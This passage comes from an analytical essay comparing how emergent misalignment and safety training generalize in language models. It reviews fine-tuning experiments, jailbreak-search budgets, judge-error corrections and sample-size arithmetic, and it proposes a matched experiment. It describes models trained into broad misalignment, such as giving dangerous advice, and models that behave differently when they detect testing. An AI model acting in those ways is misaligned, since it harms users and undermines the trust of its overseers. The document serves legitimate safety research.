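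Each version's score is an average of only 30 answers, so chance explains part of the spread, but not all of it. The team also used the fine-tuned models' scores on the Chatbot Arena prompts to find a direction in the original model's activations that predicts harmfulness. This direction predicted the effects of the random endings fairly well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

Trained misalignment can therefore be as sensitive to irrelevant text as trained safety. The experiment does not show which is more sensitive, because the team did not add the same endings to harmful requests and measure refusals.

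### Narrow misalignment can still be dangerous

A trait can be dangerous without being universal, as a defender of the usual contrast could point out. The mirror test does not make emergent misalignment any safer, because the model's good answers to other people don't help a user who follows its dangerous medical advice.

Misalignment that doesn't appear in some settings can be riskier because it is harder to notice. A developer who tested the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code only on StrongREJECT would have seen refusals fall from 99.0% to 98.1% and might have released it.

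But the reply, like Evans's point about unacceptable failure rates, is about risk. The gaps are still evidence about how far training generalizes. If failures on ciphers show that safety training generalizes narrowly, then intact refusals and a steady decline in misalignment with distance are evidence that training on insecure code also generalizes less broadly than the name "emergent misalignment" suggests.

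The mirror test has its own weakness, which favors the usual contrast. Developers want safety to hold everywhere and keep training against the failures they find. The fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code included no such effort to spread misalignment, so the gaps in that model's misalignment do not show which gaps would remain if someone deliberately trained a model to misbehave everywhere.

The fine-tuned model already had extensive safety training, and the evidence is mixed on how much that training limited the spread of misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code and put the test questions inside a coding template. The version that had only been pretrained gave misaligned answers more often than the one already trained as an assistant, though some answers were hard to distinguish from insecure code. In OpenAI's experiments, training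 on incorrect answers made the helpful-only version of GPT-4o about as misaligned as the safety-trained version.

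## Differences in learning that matched tests would not remove

Researchers could test safety and misalignment with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts and still find that misalignment spreads further. A model might find it easier to learn to be bad in general than to be bad on one subject, while the reverse might be true of good behavior. The asymmetry would then come from how models learn, and better tests would measure it more accurately without removing it.

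### Narrow and general solutions

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can fit its training examples in two ways. It can learn the narrow solution of giving bad advice only on medical questions, or it can become worse in general, which makes its medical advice worse too. Every example is about medicine, so the data alone don't favor either solution.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models tend to learn the general solution. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow one if a penalty discourages other changes. Training normally minimizes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the training answers a low probability. Soligo and colleagues added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty grows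 as the model's predictions drift away from the original model's.

They found that the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, so it fitted the training answers better. It was also more stable, meaning it held up better when the researchers perturbed what the model had learned. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), discussing the same work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add that the general solution needs a smaller change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also report that after a model has learned the narrow solution, a little training without the penalty is enough to make the misalignment spread.

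This is the best evidence for a real asymmetry because it concerns what training produces rather than which questions researchers ask afterward. Ordinary training will tend to produce a general change if that change fits the data better, takes less adjustment and lasts longer.

Kaczér and colleagues measured how well a penalty of this kind works. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples from each of four datasets and minimized

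total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model,

with λ set to 0.1. In a separate experiment they left out the penalty and added 5% more data, about 270 harmless questions with good answers. To select these, they looked for answers that an aligned model predicted much better than several misaligned models did, and they excluded refusals. In each cell below, the first figure is the misalignment rate on the eight standard questions, asked in three formats. The second is the rate on new questions about the training subject.

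| Training data | No safeguard | KL penalty | 5% selected good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

The penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misalignment, but it also weakened the narrow behavior. One reason is that Kaczér and colleagues calculated the divergence on the training examples themselves, so the penalty discouraged the answers the model was supposed to learn. It also hindered some harmless learning. When they taught the model arithmetic in which symbols such as + and − had swapped meanings, it solved 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. A penalty can therefore raise the loss for any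 behavior far from the original model's, good or bad, so the stability results are stronger evidence than a higher loss under a penalty would be.

The last column of the table weakens the case for an asymmetry. With 270 good examples, the models learned the narrow behavior fully and showed little misalignment elsewhere. The narrow solution may be hard to reach by default, but the models learned it when given a small amount of information about where the bad behavior should stop. These figures come from single training runs. Some misalignment may also remain that appears only when prompts contain certain cues, as it did in other models trained on diluted data.

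The datasets that cause emergent misalignment usually contain only bad examples. Safety training usually includes counterexamples, in the form of helpful answers to harmless requests, partly to keep the model from refusing everything. If 270 counterexamples can confine misalignment to one subject, this difference in the data may explain some of the usual contrast between how safety and misalignment generalize.

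### Other training schedules

The general solution might also result from the usual training recipe. Zhang and colleagues looked for a recipe that would avoid it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice many times with different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The rate fell smoothly in some runs, fell and then restarted in others, and rose and fell in cycles in others.

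The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned on other subjects. A large advantage would suggest that one schedule had found a narrower solution. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the biggest advantage was 1.5 points out of 100 for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness. It was about 4 points on 200 ordinary user questions and 16 to 17 points on the 24 versions of the standard questions. The advantage shrank steadily as the researchers added questions to a test, so these larger gaps are probably due to chance.

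Training loss predicted alignment much better than the schedule did. On the 320 questions, the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84, so runs that had learned the financial advice less well tended to be better aligned elsewhere.

The search covered one model, one dataset and two families of schedules. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all involve emergent misalignment. Their result makes it less likely that an ordinary schedule change would produce a narrow solution by luck. It is consistent with the success of the selected good examples, which changed the data rather than the schedule.

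### Personas and the pull of pretraining

One explanation for the general solution is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining. A bad character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate such a character, including its other behavior.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides evidence from GPT-4o's internal activity. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features people can try to interpret. Fine-tuning on bad answers increased the activity of a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

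They also produced emergent misalignment by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written answer. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Researchers still disagree about how general this representation is. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on the same direction in their internal activity, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that the directions were much less similar when the datasets differed in format. The general solution may therefore apply only across similar datasets.

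The persona explanation applies equally well to good characters, so an asymmetry would need a further reason why bad ones are easier to bring out. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a possible reason. It found that models tend to keep the distribution of text they learned in pretraining, and that the more alignment training a model had received, the faster it returned to that distribution when further training pushed it back. If narrow bad training partly undoes safety training, this tendency would favor misalignment over safety.

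This cannot be the whole explanation, because emergent misalignment also appears in models with little safety to undo, such as OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Pretraining that makes a model less misaligned doesn't seem to protect it either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models pretrained on different data. Some were much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning, but all four became emergently misaligned when fine-tuned on each of three datasets.

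### The floor effect

Evans forecast that good training would spread like bad training. An obvious way to test this is to fine-tune a model on narrow good data and look for improvement on other subjects. That experiment can't succeed with an ordinary chatbot and the standard questions, because the model already gives almost no misaligned answers, which leaves no room for a measurable decrease (a floor effect).

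Before Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned it, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 0.08% of the time. In the control models, which were trained on good answers, the rate was 0.00% for medical advice, 0.12% for security, 0.33% for legal advice and 1.34% for secure code. Training on bad answers in the same fields raised it to between 4% and 26%. The test could have detected an improvement of at most 0.08 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence that bad behavior spreads and good behavior doesn't.

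When a model starts with almost no measured misalignment, any disturbance also counts as misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training whatever the examples contain, and good examples can do little to offset this when there is almost no misalignment to reduce.

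EMERGE's scores divide each change by the room left above the starting rate, which compresses decreases. If *r* is the starting rate, the lowest possible score is

−*r* / (1 − *r*).

A behavior that starts at 10% can score no lower than −0.11, even if good training eliminates it. To measure improvements on a comparable scale, a researcher would have to divide them by *r*, the most the rate can fall.

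The effects of good training should be easier to detect on deception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the original models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception items. Halving a rate of 60% would have given a deception score of −0.75, which alone would have brought the average over eight behaviors to about −0.09. The actual average for the matched controls was −0.023, so unless other behaviors got worse, the good examples did not come close to halving deception.

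That result supports a real asymmetry, because a floor effect cannot explain it. But the good answers in the control data were probably close to what the models would have written anyway. Training changes a model less when it already predicts the examples well, and a safety-trained model predicts good answers better than bad ones. The control training may therefore have failed to spread good behavior because it taught the models little they didn't already do.

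Internal measurements can detect some changes that don't raise the misalignment score above its floor. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

### Good training on models that start out unsafe

To avoid a floor effect, researchers need a model that misbehaves often enough for them to measure improvement. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o is a weak candidate because its score of 7% came from a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on good data lowered the score or left it roughly constant, which is only slight evidence that good behavior spreads.

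In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a much less safe model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small pretrained model, to follow instructions without teaching it safety. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They then trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests.

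In the narrow versions, all 500 harmful requests were about either harassment or illegal activity. In the broad versions, they covered many kinds of harm. Another model revised the safe answers to follow one of four constitutions, which are written statements of principle. Three were based on major ethical theories (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics), and under the fourth, the model was to be subordinate to humans. The ranges below cover the four constitutions.

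| Harmful answers to requests about | Before safety training | Harassment examples | Illegal-activity examples | Broad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types of harm | 92.1% | 18.5–35.8% | 9.5–19.4% | 4.4–15.8% |
| Chemical and biological harm | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% | 4.8–14.3% | 7.6–13.8% |
| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 24.2–38.8% | 10.4–21.9% | 5.8–19.6% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 9.3–51.9% | 13.3–28.9% | 3.0–24.1% |

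Training on harassment alone more than halved harmful answers about chemical and biological harm. Del Pinal and colleagues had checked the 700 harassment examples for overlap with this category and removed the two they found. They found no overlap between the illegal-activity examples and misinformation, yet training on illegal activity cut the harmful rate on misinformation from 90.7% to 28.9% or less. When the starting harmful rate leaves room for improvement, the effect of narrow safety training clearly spreads to new subjects.

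Safety training also changed more than refusals. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Before safety training, the model agreed with 63% of the deontological statements, such as one about having duties that hold whatever the consequences. After training on harassment refusals revised under the deontological constitution, it agreed with 96%. The training answers often state their principles, so the model may partly be repeating familiar phrases. Even so, the result resembles emergent misalignment, in which narrow training also changes the opinions a model expresses.

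HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a model that refused anything alarming would score well. The test doesn't show whether the narrow training would have stopped a model from giving harmful answers to innocent questions. It also used one small model and requests in plain English, not the ciphers and less common languages in which safety training fails most clearly.

### Repairing misalignment with good examples

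Misaligned models also have room to improve. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on good answers. After 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of training steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. Health advice has no direct connection with insecure code or most of the test questions, so the good behavior had spread well beyond the subject of the training.

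The repair was less complete than it appears from these scores. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior stayed above their original levels even after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also continued to write more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. General misalignment therefore disappeared more easily than the narrow habit that had caused it. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Soligo and colleagues' result, that the general solution is more stable. But a solution can withstand random perturbations and still be quickly undone by training in the opposite direction.

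Misalignment might have appeared with fewer than 6,000 examples. The 120 examples may mostly have returned the model to behavior it had already learned, since the misaligned model was only a short fine-tuning run away from a version with extensive safety training. We therefore can't conclude from these counts that good behavior spreads fifty times as easily as bad.

The experiment therefore shows that good behavior can spread quickly when it restores earlier training. It provides less evidence about whether the same examples would improve a model that had never learned to behave well. The Mistral 7B results are better evidence on that question, but only for refusals.

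### Starting point, amount of data and kind of behavior

The evidence is clearest about the model's starting point, which determines whether good training can show any benefit. Its effect on the spread of misalignment depends on the training method. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. Under reinforcement learning, a helpful-only version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the starting point matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. Existing safety training can slow the spread of misalignment in some cases, so experiments on safety-trained models may underestimate how far misalignment would spread without it.

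The effect of the amount of data is harder to isolate, because in the fine-tuning experiments the number of examples varies along with the model, the starting point and the behavior. OpenAI's midtraining experiment did use equal numbers of documents about good and bad AI conduct, and neither kind had much effect far from its own subject. But equal numbers aren't enough for a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment depended on how well a model had learned its training data, and a safety-trained model has much more to learn from 1,000 bad answers than from 1,000 good ones.

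The most serious remaining problem is that the usual contrast, between refusing harmful requests and offering harm unasked, compares different kinds of behavior. The opposite of refusal is compliance, and training on a few hundred examples can spread either one across many types of harm. Training on bad advice spreads to other subjects, but so did training on good advice, its opposite, when it repaired GPT-4o. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas also improved Claude's own conduct in Anthropic's tests. Good and bad training therefore both generalize to new subjects, though no experiment has yet measured them from equivalent starting points.

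Models could still learn safety and misalignment differently. Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general misalignment, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison for safety. Such a study would train an unsafe model to refuse one type of harmful request, with a penalty that keeps it complying with the others, and test whether this narrow refusal is less stable than general refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues' results suggest that it would be, since refusals spread readily when nothing prevented it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that narrow safety training may sometimes weaken safety elsewhere, if the model learns a pattern of refusal that is specific to one subject and does not transfer.

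## How to run a matched comparison, and when not to match

Nobody appears to have trained one copy of a model toward good behavior and another toward bad behavior, then given both the same average-case and worst-case tests. Two teams have run parts of this experiment. One of them, Del Pinal and colleagues, trained and tested only the good copy, and measured harm only on harmful requests.

OpenAI's researchers came closer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on each set of answers. The parent model, the questions and the number of examples matched. But the test had only 44 prompts, most of them harmless, and involved no attack search.

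### One parent and equal training

The full experiment would start with a parent model that has had no safety training, so that good training has room to improve it. Researchers would collect several thousand questions on one subject, such as health, including some harmful requests, and write a good and a bad answer to each. They would then train one copy of the parent (the good descendant) on the good answers and another (the bad descendant) on the bad ones.

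Because equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal learning, the researchers should check how far each descendant moved on new health questions, and use that to scale the result:

spread = change from the parent on other subjects ÷ change from the parent on the training subject.

For example, when Del Pinal and colleagues trained a model on harassment with their virtue ethics constitution, the rate of harmful answers fell by 84.7 percentage points for harassment and 53.3 points for chemical and biological harm. The spread is the second drop divided by the first, or 0.63. For the other three constitutions, it was between 0.74 and 0.79. These ratios are rough because the test had only 21 requests about harassment.

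Floor and ceiling effects can also limit a matched comparison. If the parent model complies with 92% of harmful requests but gives misaligned answers to only 7% of benign prompts, bad training can raise the first rate by at most 8 points and good training can lower the second by at most 7. The only large effects the comparison can show are good training reducing compliance with harmful requests and bad training increasing misaligned answers to benign prompts, which is the usual unmatched contrast.

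The tests therefore need prompts on which the parent fails about half the time, such as EMERGE's deception items. For harmful requests, researchers could look for subjects on which the parent sometimes refuses, as OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini did. They should choose the prompts using one batch of the parent's answers and measure its failure rate on a fresh batch. Otherwise, some prompts will be selected by luck, and the parent's failure rate will seem to change even though the parent is the same.

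A third copy should train on neutral answers. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on benign human-written data or on examples of cheating at coding tests, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times its starting level. The bad answers appeared only in the few areas where the original model was already weak. Without a neutral copy, researchers could mistake this kind of increase for the spread of bad behavior.

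Schreiber and Goldstein control for such disturbance by subtracting the secure-code model's score from the insecure-code model's. The subtraction works for detecting emergent misalignment, but it can't separate the effects of good and bad training. A gap of 20 points between two descendants could come entirely from the bad one or half from each. Their 240 test prompts would still be useful here, because they are unfinished sentences that don't lead toward harmful endings and they work even on a model that hasn't learned to chat.

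### Samples and searches under the same limits

All the models would answer the same benign prompts and harmful requests. Some prompts would cover new subjects in plain English, and others would use new forms, such as Swahili or a cipher. The researchers would score one sampled answer to each prompt, then check whether any of N answers fails, then run an attack search.

A search for harmful answers tests only how well the good training holds up, so testing the bad descendant also requires a search for good answers. The researchers would run both searches on the parent for comparison.

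A matched comparison should give each search the same budget. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, measure the budget in calls to the target model, because every attack makes them and anyone can count them. They reran 11 published attacks with up to 100 calls per request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, had a success rate of 60.5% at 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries random variations. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. Because the ranking can change with the budget, a matched comparison should report the whole curve of success rate against number of calls instead of a single point.

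A matched comparison should also use several search methods, since a descendant could look robust only because one method fails against it. With 100 calls per request, an attack called Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 96.0% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but on none to one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, even though other attacks did well on that model.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead budgets by the total number of arithmetic operations performed by the target, attacker and judge. But according to He and colleagues, outsiders can't measure this for commercial models, and equal computation can involve very different numbers of calls. Here the researchers control all the models, which are the same size, so they can report both computation and calls.

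Neither budget includes work done before the search. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compares attacks under a shared limit on perplexity, a measure of how unlike ordinary text a prompt is, and counts their total computation. The paper points out that a jailbreak copied from the internet would add nothing to that total. Many prompts for breaking refusals are public, but there is no comparable collection for getting a misaligned model to behave well. Both searches should therefore start without ready-made prompts.

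The same limits on length, perplexity and content would apply to both searches. Neither could use prompts that tell the model to play a villain or a saint, because of the ceiling problem.

A successful search may have found one odd prompt or a whole region of prompts that produce bad behavior. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes preliminary work on telling these cases apart. After an investigator agent learns which features of a scenario matter, the researchers vary those features in a controlled way to see how the behavior depends on them.

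### What each result would mean

In the table below, a trait "gives way" when the good descendant gives a bad answer or the bad descendant gives a good one. All comparisons are with the parent. The predictions are inferences from the arithmetic and from the experiments described earlier, not results.

| Test | If the asymmetry is wholly methodological | If it is partly methodological | If it is real |
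|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts, one answer | Good and bad behavior spread equally | Bad behavior spreads somewhat further | Bad behavior spreads much further |
| Harmful requests, one answer | Equal spread to new subjects and new forms | Equal spread to new subjects, but good behavior spreads less to new forms | Good behavior spreads less to both |
| Benign prompts, any of N | Both traits give way after similar numbers of answers | Good behavior gives way somewhat sooner | Good behavior gives way much sooner |
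| Harmful requests, any of N | Both give way after similar numbers, in every form | Good behavior gives way sooner only in new forms | Good behavior gives way sooner even in plain English |
| Benign prompts, search | Both searches need similar numbers of calls | Breaking good behavior takes somewhat fewer calls | Breaking good behavior takes far fewer calls |
| Harmful requests, search | Both searches need similar numbers of calls | Breaking good behavior takes fewer calls only if the search may change the form | Breaking good behavior takes fewer calls even if the form is fixed |

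The asymmetry could also be reversed, because a bad descendant like the insecure-code version of GPT-4o would fail after one or two answers, perhaps well before the good descendant did.

The same data could show how much of the usual contrast comes from measurement. The researchers would first compare the good descendant after 1,000 answers per prompt with the bad descendant after one, as studies in the two literatures in effect do. They would then compare both after one answer. Any part of the gap that disappeared would be due to the number of attempts. They should choose the scale for measuring the gap in advance, since it can look different in failure rates, ratios and numbers of attempts.

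### One judge, checked on every model

Zhang and colleagues don't mix judges within a paired comparison, and the same rule should apply here. But a single judge can still make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

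If people label a sample of each model's answers, the researchers can estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) and correct for them. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test answers and the human-labeled sample.

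The correction can make a comparison less accurate if the judge's error rates come from the wrong system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally unsafe systems that the judge scored at 0.46 and 0.60. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates for that system gives the true rate of 0.5 for both. Correcting both scores with the error rates for the first system gives 0.50 and 0.73, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

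Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing the judge's error rates between models can even reverse the result. In one comparison on exam questions, it produced a confident verdict in favor of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and being cautious when the value is small or differs between models. Equal values are not enough to justify sharing the rates, however, since TPR − FPR is 0.6 for both systems in the example above.

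The judge needs a separate check for each test and each model, because strange prompts can produce unusual answers that the judge may misgrade. In the any-of-N tests and the searches, people should review every apparent success, since one false positive is enough to count a prompt as broken or end a search early.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a descendant gives no bad answers in 800 tries. If its true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^800. The largest p that keeps the chance at 5% or more is

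1 − 0.05^(1/800) = 0.37%.

If a judge finds no bad answers among 800, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about one in 270, or 0.37%. If the judge catches only 80% of bad answers, the limit rises to 0.47%.

In a common test, a model answers eight questions 100 times each. The 0.37% bound then applies to the average rate on those eight questions, but not to the wider set of questions of the same kind. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 800 answers provide about as much information about the wider set as 73 independent ones. Asking 800 different questions once each would be much more informative.

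In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a clean result needs to support various claims.

| Aim | Failure rate of 1% | Failure rate of 0.1% | Failure rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate passes cleanly less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result favors half this rate over this rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
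| A clean result favors half this rate over this rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Comparing two models usually takes more prompts than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, researchers need about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. None of the eight existing test suites that Kaur examined is that large. By the same formula, detecting a larger fall, from 20% to 10%, takes about 200 prompts per model with a two-sided test.

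The matched experiment has to compare two changes. If g, b and r are the failure rates of the good descendant, the bad descendant and the parent, the difference between the bad descendant's rise and the good descendant's fall is

(b − r) − (r − g) = b + g − 2r.

Errors in the parent's rate matter most because r counts twice, so the parent should give about twice as many answers as each descendant. If all three rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 785 independent answers from each descendant and 1,570 from the parent. Using the same prompts for every model would reduce these numbers somewhat.

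When an attacker sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, the whole search counts as one trial, not 100. A second independent trial has to start the search again without using anything from the first.

A failed search is evidence that a model is safe only if the same kind of search succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the procedure instead breaks safe models 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. Researchers therefore need to test their searches on models with known behavior before relying on them.

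### Problems that more answers can't solve

A larger sample makes the measured failure rate more precise only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real messages. No matter how many such prompts a model passes, the result puts no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use unless something links test performance to ordinary performance. The real messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble what actual attackers write.

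Repeating familiar wordings can't show whether a model has learned to avoid a harm or only to recognize certain phrases. To find out, the test needs rewordings and kinds of attack that nobody used in training. If the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently, repeating the test only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

Ten thousand answers from one good and one bad descendant can establish how those two models differ, but not whether good and bad training generally produce that difference. Random details of training alone made some of the inoculated models behave very differently. Researchers would need to do several training runs on each kind of data, then repeat the whole experiment with other subjects and parent models.

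The required sample soon becomes impractically large for very rare failures. Even favoring a true failure rate of 0.0005% over 0.001% by only 2 to 1 takes about 139,000 prompts with no failures. Kaur argues that for failures this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

### Different threats and different measures

It is sensible for the two literatures to use different measures because they study different dangers. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request, so the success rate after many attempts is a good measure of that danger. A bored person asking for suggestions isn't trying to get a harmful answer, so the average rate of harmful answers is a better measure in that case. On this view, both literatures already use the right measure, and matching them would make at least one set of results less useful.

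This is a good reason to estimate the two risks separately. The standard of evidence can also depend on the stakes. In Kaur's framework, a regulator who starts undecided and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should require a clean result that favors safety by 100 to 1, as in the last row of the table above. A regulator concerned with a milder harm could accept much weaker evidence.

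The claim that misalignment generalizes more widely than safety compares two effects of training, so both need to be measured the same way. A swimming teacher might judge one pupil by her slowest length, because that pupil plans to swim at sea, and another by his average time per length. Both choices may be reasonable, but the teacher can't tell from those two times which pupil is faster.

Either worst-case search or average-case sampling is an acceptable standard, as long as it applies to both safety and misalignment. If safety by definition has to withstand attack, as a defender of the usual contrast could argue, then misalignment should also have to withstand a search for prompts that make a misaligned model behave well.

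The division between attackers who search and ordinary users who don't is also less clear than the argument assumes. When a very large number of people use a model, their questions amount to an enormous search that nobody is directing. Jones and colleagues call the resulting danger aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior when each of n prompts gets one answer. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it equals

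1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million prompts have a 63% chance of causing at least one, and ten million almost certainly will. Jones and colleagues found that the risk of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one.

Small tests can easily miss such a danger. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers has a 92% chance of showing no failures in an 800-answer test, but it would give about 100,000 bad answers in every billion. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast the aggregate risk of one specific harmful output across as many as 500,000 prompts. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, which is too imprecise for many decisions but much better than assuming that a test with no failures means no risk.

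Even for a widely used model, the expected number of accidents is the average failure rate multiplied by the number of answers, so adversarial search is not the right measure of accidental harm. But developers have to estimate average failure rates far lower than most tests of emergent misalignment can detect.

Average-case sampling also matters for misuse, because many people who want harmful help will ask once, in plain words, and give up if the model refuses. The success rate of a single plain request describes the risk from these people better than the result of a long expert search.
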